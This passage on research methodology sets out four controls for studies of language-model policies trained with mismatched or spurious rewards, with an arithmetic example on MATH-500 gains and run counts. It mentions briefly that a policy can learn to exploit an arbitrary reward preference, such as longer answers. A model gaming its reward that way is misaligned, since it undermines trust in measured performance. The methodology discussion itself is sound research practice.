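In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, the researchers recommend testing several model families and including uninformative rewards as a control. Wu, Zhang and colleagues recommend benchmarks without contamination. For a study of mismatched reward models, this suggests four controls:

1. Train a policy on random scores with the same average and spread as the reward model's scores.
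2. Train another with a shuffled reward model: score the outputs as usual, then exchange the scores at random among outputs for the same prompt. This keeps the reward variance but removes the connection with quality.
3. Repeat the comparison with a policy from a second model family.
4. Test the policies on material newer than the model's training data. For summaries, this could mean recently published articles.

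Shuffling a reward model's scores is different from training the reward model on shuffled ratings. A reward model trained on shuffled ratings would still give consistent scores, so the policy could learn to exploit an arbitrary preference, such as one for long answers. Running both experiments would show whether a gain requires a consistent reward or only the training itself.

The controls can considerably change how a result is interpreted. Suppose a mismatched reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 25 points, or 86% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Subtracting the 21.4-point gain from random rewards from both figures would leave 3.6 points out of 7.7, or 47%. The subtraction is only approximate, because the gains may not simply add up. With correct rewards, for example, the model first wrote more code and then less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved.

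Each control needs several runs. In the most extreme case Mao and colleagues report, a single run would probably have gained almost nothing, while the best of 16 runs gained 66.5 points. For the summarization experiments, one random-reward run per target language would have added six PPO runs to the original 36, and five per language would have added 30.
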